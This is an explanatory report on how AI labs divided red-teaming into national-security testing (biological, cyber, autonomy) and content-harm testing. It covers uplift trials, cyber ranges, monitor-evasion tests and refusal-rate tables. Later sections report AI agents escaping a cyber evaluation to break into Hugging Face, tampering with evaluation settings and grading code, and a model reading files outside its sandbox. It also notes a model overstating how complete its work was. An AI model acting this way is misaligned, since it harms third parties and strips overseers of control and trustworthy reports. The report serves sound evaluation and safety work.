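# National-security red-teaming and content-harm red-teaming at AI labs: how they divided and what the division did

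## How red-teaming at AI labs divided in two

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses before others do. The term comes from military war games, which in the United States set a "blue team" against an enemy "red team". Computer security borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a particular network. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use the term more loosely. Their red-teamers usually write prompts meant to draw out something the model should not produce. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, acknowledged that AI red-teaming had no established best practices (CSET, 2025).

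Red-teaming at AI labs covers two different activities. National-security red-teaming tests whether a model could help cause mass harm through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, through hacking, or by acting autonomously. Content-harm red-teaming tests whether a model produces output that is toxic, biased, exploitative or forbidden by the developer's usage policy. In 2022 and early 2023, labs did both in the same exercises. By the middle of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs whose arrangements are easiest to trace, had given them separate teams or methods.

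The division differs by lab and was never complete. Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, which it says studies what advanced AI means for national security. But Anthropic's list of safety practices, last updated in July 2026, still has a single entry on red-teaming that covers risks ranging from deception and unexpected new capabilities to fraud and incitement to violence. OpenAI's current arrangement is in dispute. The company denies that it disbanded its catastrophic-risk team in July 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*.

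### One exercise for every harm

Anthropic's first large published red-teaming exercise relied on ordinary people. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to "get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. After the conversation, which usually lasted no more than four turns, the worker scored the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The project collected 38,961 attacks, about 35% of which succeeded by the workers' own scores. Anthropic then trained a separate model on the workers' choices to score replies for harmlessness,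 and used those scores to build safer versions of the assistant.

Ganguli and colleagues considered the concept of "harmful" too complex and subjective to define, so they left it to each worker's judgement. This led to low agreement when three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised it only to 0.49.

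This is tolerable for insults and slurs, because if people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, the developer needs to know that too. Most of the attacks were of roughly this sort. The most common topics in the reviewed sample were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying, and bullying. But some workers asked for instructions to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues admitted that they did not know how to score the answers. A worker who doesn't know chemistry can't tell a working recipe from a false one stated confidently. The researchers also found no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on code, and thought that showing the interface to more domain experts might have produced some. One remedy they proposed was to have outside organisations with specialist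 knowledge do some of the testing.

OpenAI was already recruiting specialists. From August 2022 it brought in outside experts to test GPT-4, and it published the results in March 2023 in a system card, the report that a developer issues with a model to describe its safety tests and their results. According to the card, which OpenAI appended to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 experts took part. Their fields included fairness, disinformation, trust and safety, law, education and healthcare, and also chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. It was one exercise with one pool of testers, and the findings sit side by side:

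- On weapons, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. The testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances, and its longer answers were more likely to contain errors.
- On hacking, GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. Given background on a target, it drafted realistic phishing messages.
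- On disinformation, testers judged that it could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor.
- On bias, some versions hedged when a user asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

OpenAI also had the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The center concluded that the model probably could not yet do so.

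The same card shows the start of a division in method, though not in staff. Alongside the experts' open-ended probing, OpenAI built automated tests for categories in its content policy, such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. These tests measured how likely the model was to produce forbidden text when prompted for it. People and classifiers (separate models that flag a defined kind of harm) sorted the replies. The weapons testers instead timed GPT-4 against a search engine. This was an early, rough measure of what labs now call uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with ordinary tools.

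Microsoft worked in a similar way before building GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. More than 20 of its own specialists in law, policy, security, engineering and responsible AI explored the raw model together. The company also gave access to a small group of national-security experts and interviewed them about what they found. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, described this work in an *Issue Brief* in October 2023. The brief's definition of red-teaming covered both harmful capabilities and harmful outputs, and its case studies ranged from automated searches for offensive replies to biosecurity experts' attempts to get dangerous help from a model. By the time it appeared, the labs had begun to separate the two kinds of red-teaming.

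### Five steps, July 2023 to June 2024

On 21 July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) listed red-teaming first and put all the risks to be tested in a single list, which included biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use and control of physical systems, models' capacity to copy themselves, and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". Other parts of the text separated these subjects. The red-teaming commitment called for a specialised regime that drew on independent domain experts, partly to protect against national-security threats. A later commitment, headed "Trust", grouped bias and discrimination with privacy, the protection of children and the work of trust-and-safety teams. These teams write a company's usage rules, detect violations and act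 against accounts. Social media companies had them long before chatbots existed, and Ganguli and colleagues had interviewed people in the field when they designed their study.

The first clear statement that the two kinds of testing needed different people came five days later, in Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which distinguished the new work from the company's earlier research with crowdworkers. Anthropic argued that testing in areas relevant to national security has to start from a threat model, which specifies what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate it would have to be. Writing one takes people with decades of experience in the field, and these experts and language-model specialists then need more than 100 hours to probe one subject properly. Over six months, Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with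 biosecurity experts, who learned to jailbreak the model, or find inputs that make it give help it was trained to refuse. They used a private interface without the public product's monitoring, and found that the model could sometimes produce expert-level knowledge useful to an attacker.

Secrecy was the other reason, and it may have mattered as much as expertise. Ganguli and colleagues had released their attacks as a public dataset, with some personal information filtered out, so that others could learn from them. Anthropic treated the details of the biology project as highly sensitive and published only general conclusions. A good test for bioweapons knowledge partly describes what a bioweapons maker needs to know, so the testers need secure systems and trusted partners. Running that kind of project and a crowdsourced one with the same staff and practices is hard. Anthropic announced that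 it was building a dedicated research team for frontier threats, and noted that governments already knew the field, which made national security a natural subject for cooperation.

In October 2023 OpenAI founded a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Mądry. The team combined capability assessment, evaluations and internal red-teaming, and covered four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, autonomous replication, and "individualized persuasion". The categories did not include bias, which had been on the White House list three months earlier. In the announcement, OpenAI described the July commitments as "centrally including the frontier risks" on the agenda of that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain. This is a narrower reading than the text of the commitments suggests.

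Persuasion was hard to place on either side of the new boundary. Trust-and-safety teams had handled political influence and online radicalisation, and the GPT-4 testers had treated them as disinformation. When OpenAI held a public contest for overlooked catastrophic risks, roughly 70% of the entrants stressed that its models could make malicious people more persuasive. So from the start, the catastrophic-risk team was responsible for part of what looked like content harm.

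In written evidence to a Senate forum on 6 December 2023, Mądry separated catastrophic risk from bias, hallucination and misuse. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) is almost entirely about catastrophic risk. A single sentence near the end mentions the other three as problems OpenAI was also working on.

Dave Willner, the head of OpenAI's old trust-and-safety team, had meanwhile stepped down in July. According to The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*, the team's job had been to stop OpenAI's models and products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content, and the company appeared to have quietly given up a months-long search for a new leader. TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which relayed the same news report, listed the three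 teams that would replace the division: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness.

Of the three teams, Safety Systems was the nearest successor. It looked after models already in use, and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* lists protecting users' privacy and preventing false information among its tasks. Preparedness, which had existed since October, assessed models for catastrophic risk, and Superalignment studied how to control future AI that surpasses human intelligence. Neither was an obvious home for work on hate speech. The evidence that OpenAI dropped its search for a new head is a single news report about the company's internal affairs. The three-team structure is better documented, because OpenAI presented it publicly that December.

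OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was an early frontier-safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Anthropic had issued its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's version rated each of the four Preparedness categories from "low" to "critical", and a model that still rated "critical" after safeguards could not be developed further. The categories did not include toxicity or bias.

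By June 2024 Anthropic was treating the division as a matter of method. It published an overview of four approaches it used to red-team its models: testing by domain experts, testing by other language models, testing of images and other media, and open-ended testing by crowds or the public. *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that, within expert testing, Anthropic named trust-and-safety, national-security and region-specific risks separately. The trust-and-safety method, which Anthropic calls Policy Vulnerability Testing, also used outside specialists, and VentureBeat listed election interference, extremism and hate speech among its subjects. Both kinds of red-teaming now used experts, though different ones looking for different things, so the 2023 contrast between crowdworkers and experts no longer held.

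### The most a model can do, and how often it misbehaves

National-security red-teaming looks for a maximum. The tester wants to know the most dangerous thing a model can do for a determined person, and a refusal only gets in the way of finding out. For this reason labs often test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. In the biology test in *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI assigned experts and novices at random to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research version of GPT-4o that it had specially trained to answer risky questions directly. The questions followed the process from first idea to release. If $p_{\text{model}}$ is the pass rate of people working with a model and $p_{\text{internet}}$ the pass rate of those with the internet alone, a simple measure of uplift is

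$$U = p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{internet}}.$$

Content-harm red-teaming measures how often a model's replies break the policy. The tester sends $n$ prompts to the model that customers will use, with its safeguards on, and reports $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of replies that break the policy. Here a suitable refusal counts as a success.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose a model refuses 999 of 1,000 requests for help with a pathogen and answers the last one correctly and in full. Its violation rate of 0.1% would be excellent if the requests were for rude jokes, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one answer. A version of the same model without refusals might answer all 1,000. Testing the maximum would reveal nothing about hate speech, because practically any language model can write a slur. Testers instead need to measure how often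 a model does so and how little provocation it takes.

The two kinds of red-teaming also differ in how much harm a single bad reply can do. One bad reply may be enough to harm a teenager who asks about self-harm. In the Frontier Model Forum's brief, Anthropic argued that one alarming output is not enough to cause real-world harm in a national-security domain, because an attacker needs precise and reliable information across many linked tasks.

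In practice these definitions overlap. CSET found the distinction between red-teaming and capability elicitation, which means testing a system to learn what it can do, "particularly unclear", and people often use the terms interchangeably. Much of what labs call national-security red-teaming is elicitation, because the safeguards have been removed and there is no defence to attack. CSET suggested that tests of a model's defences might always include a version without safeguards for comparison. OpenAI had done something close to this in the GPT-4 system card, which showed replies from an early version with few safeguards next to replies from the released version. Such a comparison shows both what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards prevent.

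The purpose of red-teaming also varies with who does the testing, as CSET pointed out. A company selling a product worries mainly about product safety, which may mean anything from false answers to content that regulators ban. An organisation concerned with national security cares mostly about society-wide harm, and that concern drove the early CBRN exercises. Before anyone writes a prompt, whoever organises the exercise has to predict what harm the model might do, and that prediction determines who is on the red team, which scenarios they try and what the developer does with the results. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding GPT-4 testers, who mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

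An AI lab has both purposes, which is a fair reason to have two teams. But each team can be wrong in its own way. CSET stressed that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. When biologists fail to get dangerous help from a model, they may not have found the right way to ask. A low rate of toxic replies holds only for the prompts that testers thought to include.

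## How labs test for biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities

To test for dangerous capabilities, a lab first has experts write a threat model. The experts then probe a helpful-only version of the AI model at length, and engineers turn their findings into automated tests that they can repeat on every later model. For some risks, the lab also has people attempt a stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some without. Finally, the lab compares the results with a threshold it set in advance.

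These steps are easiest to follow in Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is the public version, and its safeguards block risky work in biology and hacking. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

### Thresholds for weapons and hacking

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that people now need to develop new weapons of that kind. This means that a well-funded team with the model could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it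 would otherwise need.

CB-1 concerns beginners and weapons that already exist, so testers can check the model's answers against what experts know. For CB-2, which concerns work that nobody has done, testers have no answer key and have to judge whether an idea is new and whether it would work. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether any model has reached the CB-1 threshold, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model as a precaution. It judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

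Anthropic uses two tiers to classify models' hacking capabilities. A Tier 1 model gives useful technical help with known methods of attack but still needs people to carry out a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations alone and develops new methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and thinks it is getting closer to Tier 2.

### Experts and a model that does not refuse

Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in its expert red-teaming, uplift trials and automated CB-1 tests, so it took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1.

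The helpful-only snapshot is not quite the model that Anthropic released. It still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific weaknesses are worse than those of the finished model. Those weaknesses are the main reason for the CB-2 decision, so testing the snapshot could make the released model seem less dangerous than it is. Anthropic says testers could readily see similar weaknesses in the finished model, and that the problem only modestly lowers its confidence.

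In the red-teaming, specialists in biological and chemical defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated the result. The uplift scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model the top rating.

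A split like the chemists' is hard to interpret on a five-point scale with so few raters. The chemists were specialists who disagreed about whether the model was useful, while the crowdworkers of 2022 disagreed about what was harmful, which is partly a matter of taste. How the chemists questioned the model may explain part of the gap. Anthropic's science fellows, who joined the red-teaming for the first time, reported that they needed their subject knowledge to frame questions that got useful answers. The raters found the fellows' plans only marginally feasible.

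The model offered optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Experts noticed these errors, but people who didn't know the subject carried them into the next step of the plan. This is mildly reassuring for CB-1, since that threshold concerns beginners.

Experts don't have time to test every model, so when Anthropic spent 150 hours working with biosecurity experts in 2023, it already wanted to turn that work into automated tests. The project also found signs that larger models were more capable in biology. By 2026 the automated tests were wide-ranging. For each test, Anthropic sets a score that it considers notable.

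| Test | What counts as notable | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA design against order screening | All criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All criteria for 1 of 10 |
| RNA sequence modelling and design | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Exceeded |
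| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | Better than a specialised protein model used alone | Exceeded |

The first three tests relate to CB-1 and the last two to CB-2. The RNA test is the most carefully built. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had already given it to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours to work out from a small set of measurements how a sequence's make-up affects its function, and then to design better sequences. Anthropic gave the model a two-hour limit and eight attempts. The sequences are unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. One of the eight attempts beat the best human at prediction.

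Mythos 5.1 therefore passed the basic mark on both CB-2 tests, but Anthropic decided that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic calls each test necessary but insufficient, since a model that passes may still lack other skills the threshold requires. It based its decision on the reports of experts, who found that the model rarely had a new idea, kept returning to the same design, misjudged strategy, sometimes misstated what published papers had found, and planned experiments that ignored the limits it had been given.

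### People with and without the model

An uplift trial, such as OpenAI's biology test of GPT-4o, tries to measure directly what the experts estimate. Instead of subtracting the control group's result from that of the group with the model, labs often report the ratio of the two average scores:

$$R = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{model}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{control}}}$$

An uplift ratio needs to be reported with the raw scores. If graders mark written plans out of 100, and the control group averages 20 while the group with the model averages 50, the ratio is 50/20 = 2.5. Averages of 2 and 5 would give the same ratio, although both groups would have failed badly. The ratio would be only 1.5 if the averages were 60 and 90, although the second group's plans would be close to complete.

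The ratio also has a ceiling. If the control group averages 25%, perfect plans from everyone in the model group would give a ratio of 4, so no result could reach a threshold of 5. The ratio is also noisy in small trials. If the standard error (the usual measure of how far a sample's average may stray from the true one) were 6 points in each group in the example above, it would be 12% of the model group's score and 30% of the control group's. These combine to $\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.30^2} \approx 0.32$, so the ratio would be 2.5 give or take about 0.8, with most of that uncertainty coming from the control group.

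Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported small trials of this kind from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic employees and outside participants answered written questions about acquiring a biological weapon and planning its use. The groups with Claude seemed to do better than those with only the internet. But even the best plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

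Two months later, in May 2025, Anthropic published a trial with Claude Opus 4 in which people had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping novices, and released it under stricter safeguards. Participants in these trials planned on paper and never handled a pathogen, so the results cover only part of what stops a novice.

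Trials with novices matter less once a lab assumes that its models can help them. CB-2 requires a harder comparison, between ordinary scientists and the world's best. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and a consultancy called Frontier Design Group used a defensive task to examine this comparison. They formed five teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with a specialist in using language models, and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists.

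The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. This is the strongest evidence in the biology results that the model narrows the gap between experts and generalists. The evidence is limited because there were only five teams and all of them had the model. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it, but the study did not test this.

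Anthropic repeated the approach with Mythos 5.2, the successor it released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier model. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

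Such estimates deserve some suspicion. In one survey, Anthropic's technical staff guessed, on average, that an earlier Claude model made them about four times as productive. METR, a research group that tests AI for autonomy, suspects that this figure was too high.

### One success and many failures

CSET warned that failures prove little about what a model can't do, whereas a single success proves that it can do something. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.3$ and three attempts, this is 0.34, so about one tester in three would wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task. Even after ten straight failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 26%. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs a far lower success rate than that.

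The formula also assumes that the testers got the best out of the model, which is often the larger worry. In 2025 Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested Claude on simulated networks of about 50 computers. Claude could not complete an attack on its own. With a set of software tools built for the purpose, the same model reproduced an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data from a credit agency. Testers now try to allow for this. For ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in exploiting known software flaws, Anthropic also runs a version that prompts the model to keep trying whenever it gives up early.

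The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has produced the clearest series of results. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In 3 of 10 attempts, the later version also solved an industrial range that no previous model had solved.

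The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company network that follows many of the usual recommendations for defence. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak path for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

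OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, which shows that the range was not simply easy. By the same arithmetic as before, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put its true success rate above roughly 78%.

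But that rate depends on the conditions of the test. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The lack of defenders matters most, because a real company might have noticed an intruder at some point in 15 hours, and Zero Energy could not test for that.

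*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware that found limits to the model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", but GPT-6 Astra might do better with more attempts or better tools.

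### Autonomy and the pace of research

Labs once tested autonomy by checking whether a model could copy itself and gather resources, but the threat models have since changed. Anthropic now has one for AI systems that have broad access to sensitive assets and might secretly misuse it, and another for AI that automates the work of large research teams, including AI research.

To test whether a model can evade oversight, testers give it a hidden side task and see whether it can finish without a monitoring model noticing. On one such test, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had reached 15% in both settings against an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining its current oversight. However, the new monitor is stronger, so the comparison reflects changes in both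 the model and the monitor and is weaker evidence about the model alone.

A model crosses the second threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. To judge the speed-up, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Its main evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its staff is that they used the model every day before release and did not find it close to doing their jobs. Mythos 5.1 presented guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and repeated actions that weren't working. It also scored slightly below another Claude model, Opus 5, on an internal test of diagnosing real faults that Anthropic's engineers had solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its staff would score at least 85%.

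METR, an outside evaluator, examined the same question with ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1. It found the model very strong at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear numerical score. The model was still below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument, where judgement counts for more. METR thought Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks.

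People now disagree about the doubling threshold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this one either. Mowshowitz objected, citing a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. That estimate is too uncertain to show that the true figure is below 2, and Anthropic acknowledged in September that its own indicators lag behind events. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic about CB-2, so this was not a general complaint that the company sets its thresholds too high.

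### The case for specialists

The argument for giving this work to a separate group is that it requires time, rare expertise and secrecy, and the results since 2023 mostly support it. Zero Energy took five months to build. Virologists had to write the biology tests, and other specialists had to grade the answers. A general-purpose tester or an ordinary grading model would probably have marked as correct the wrong figures that Mythos 5.1 stated confidently in its plans.

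If generalists with a good model can write plans that graders mistake for specialists' work, however, as the crop exercise suggests, a lab may need fewer specialists to attempt the tasks. It will still need them to judge the results. In that exercise, it was the specialists who noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged, and independent experts graded the plans.

The need for secrecy is harder to get around, because a published test might inform an attacker and is useless once a model has seen it in training. Anthropic has the US nuclear security agency test its models for nuclear knowledge in a classified setting. These problems apply less strongly to research automation, where the relevant experts are the lab's own staff. They clearly have the expertise, but they are also building the model.

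### Proxies, full marks and missing evidence

All of these tests are proxies, because labs cannot ask volunteers to build the weapon, and some are poor proxies. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA screening test because it now doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. The automatic grader may reject valid approaches and pass others that would never yield a working virus, so Anthropic cannot treat the score even as a cautious overestimate of the model's ability.

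Even good proxy tests become less useful as models improve. Claude passed the expert average on the image-based virology test by early 2025, and the last three models tested scored 0.55, 0.59 and 0.58. Scores could still rise, but the test no longer provides new information about risk. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Models also solved the Zero Energy range on their first attempt, though the AI Security Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

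When a test becomes too easy to be useful, testers can sometimes rebuild it with new problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version made from security flaws found in the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have done better on the older flaws partly because they were in its training data. Whatever the cause, the first score alone would have greatly overstated the model's ability on new flaws.

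When the tests no longer distinguish between models, labs rely on judgement. In June 2026 Anthropic said its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help a well-resourced attacker. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, and asked what higher number would have triggered CB-2. The question is fair, because CB-2 is defined in words and the numerical marks on the automated tests do not settle whether a model meets that definition. Mowshowitz thought the decisions were mostly good but doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

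Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed many of its measures of research acceleration from the public version of its risk report. METR's review of Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on one source that METR could not disclose. METR also said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds. Outsiders can check more of Zero Energy, because a government institute ran the test and published a technical report, but they still have to trust the institute's account of a network that nobody else can attack.

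### The Hugging Face break-in

In a cyber evaluation, a lab tells a capable model to attack targets, so safety depends on keeping the model inside the test. That containment failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose platform people use to share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

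The agents seem to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored more than to steal the answers. This damages the test as well as the victim, because a score is evidence of hacking skill only if the model earned it by hacking the target. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An agent that can do that can in principle set its own score, high or low.

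The break-in also produced evidence that no one had planned to collect. Agents coordinated at scale and got out of an environment that their developer thought was sealed, which is close to what autonomy tests look for. Because this happened in a cyber test, a lab that files cyber and autonomy results separately could easily have scored the hacking and missed the evidence about autonomy.

Other labs have had milder versions of the problem. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. It had already raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6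 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. That finding comes from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, so after July the first question is whether the model could reach the grading code.

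## How labs test for toxic, biased and policy-violating output

To test for forbidden content, a lab sends the model a large set of prompts, grades the replies against the lab's rules, and compares the share that break them with the previous model's share. Software can do most of this, so labs repeat the test whenever they launch a model. The test rarely requires a sealed network or experts with security clearance.

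### From a usage policy to a score

Anthropic's testers take their categories from the company's Usage Policy, which sets out what people may and may not do with Claude. The Safeguards team both writes the policy and tests whether the model follows it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team considers five kinds of harm when it writes the rules: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. It uses these to guide its thinking, not as a grading system. By September 2026, Anthropic's standard tests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, with subjects such as illegal substances, disordered eating and targeted violence.

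For each area, testers need harmful requests, which the model should decline or redirect, and legitimate requests on the same subject, which it should answer. Without the legitimate requests, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Paid outsiders do some of the work. Anthropic still hires workers through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, as it did in 2022.

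To test longer conversations, a policy expert describes an imaginary user's persona, goal and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user in conversation with the model under test. Anthropic's newest test of this kind concerns influence operations, which pass off coordinated messages as independent opinion. Each of its 16 scenarios produces ten conversations. Many of the requests look like ordinary office work, such as sorting posts or debugging code, and the simulated user reveals the deception only gradually. Partial help towards the harmful goal counts as a failure.

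A grading model reads the replies, and people check its work. Failures are rare, so the grader has to be very accurate. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 replies are harmful, and that the grader catches all five but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 15 replies, and the measured failure rate will be three times the true one. People who review only the flagged replies can remove these false alarms but can't find harmful replies that the grader missed, so they also need to read some of the replies that passed. Anthropic uses Claude models as graders. These may fail to recognize the same harms as the Claude model under test, but they probably apply a rule more consistently than the crowdworkers of 2022 did.

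### Comparing one model with the last

Anthropic runs these tests with the model's refusal training in place but without the classifiers and monitoring that surround it in real use. It reports results for two settings. For the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, Anthropic tests the model with no added instructions. For claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, the model follows standing instructions called a system prompt. The figures for Opus 4.8 below come from the July 2026 system card, and the others come from September's.

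| Claude model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Legitimate requests refused, API | Legitimate requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |

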